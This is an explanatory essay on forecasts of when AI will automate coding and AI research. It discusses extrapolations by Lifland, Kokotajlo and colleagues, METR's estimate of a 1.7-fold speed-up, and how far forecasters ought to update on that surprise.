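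In August, Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged serious weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. In this simple extrapolation, the gain rises from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

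Agreement between extrapolations is weak evidence that any of them is right, because an unexpected change in the technology affects them all. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies have made. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave similar dates, but these methods are also extrapolations and could all be wrong in the same direction.

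Less than three months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even under Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4%.

The whole group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone differs from the automated coder, so the new date doesn't belong in the table above. Kokotajlo had earlier given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

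The new date doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop. One of the group's extrapolations assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration and gives July or September 2027. An extrapolation of the speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median moved to February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

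Keeping only the runs that match an estimate treats the estimate as certain, but METR had said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Suppose METR's finding was ten times as likely in a world where AI had really sped progress up by 1.7 times or more as in one where it hadn't. A forecaster who had given that larger effect a 4% chance should then raise it to 29%. That is a very large update, but a smaller effect is still more likely.

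The forecasters had good reason to go further than that. A surprise this large also suggests that the forecasting model was wrong. They looked for its faults but reached no firm conclusion. How far to go depends on whether one trusts METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't see or the model that failed to predict the jump.
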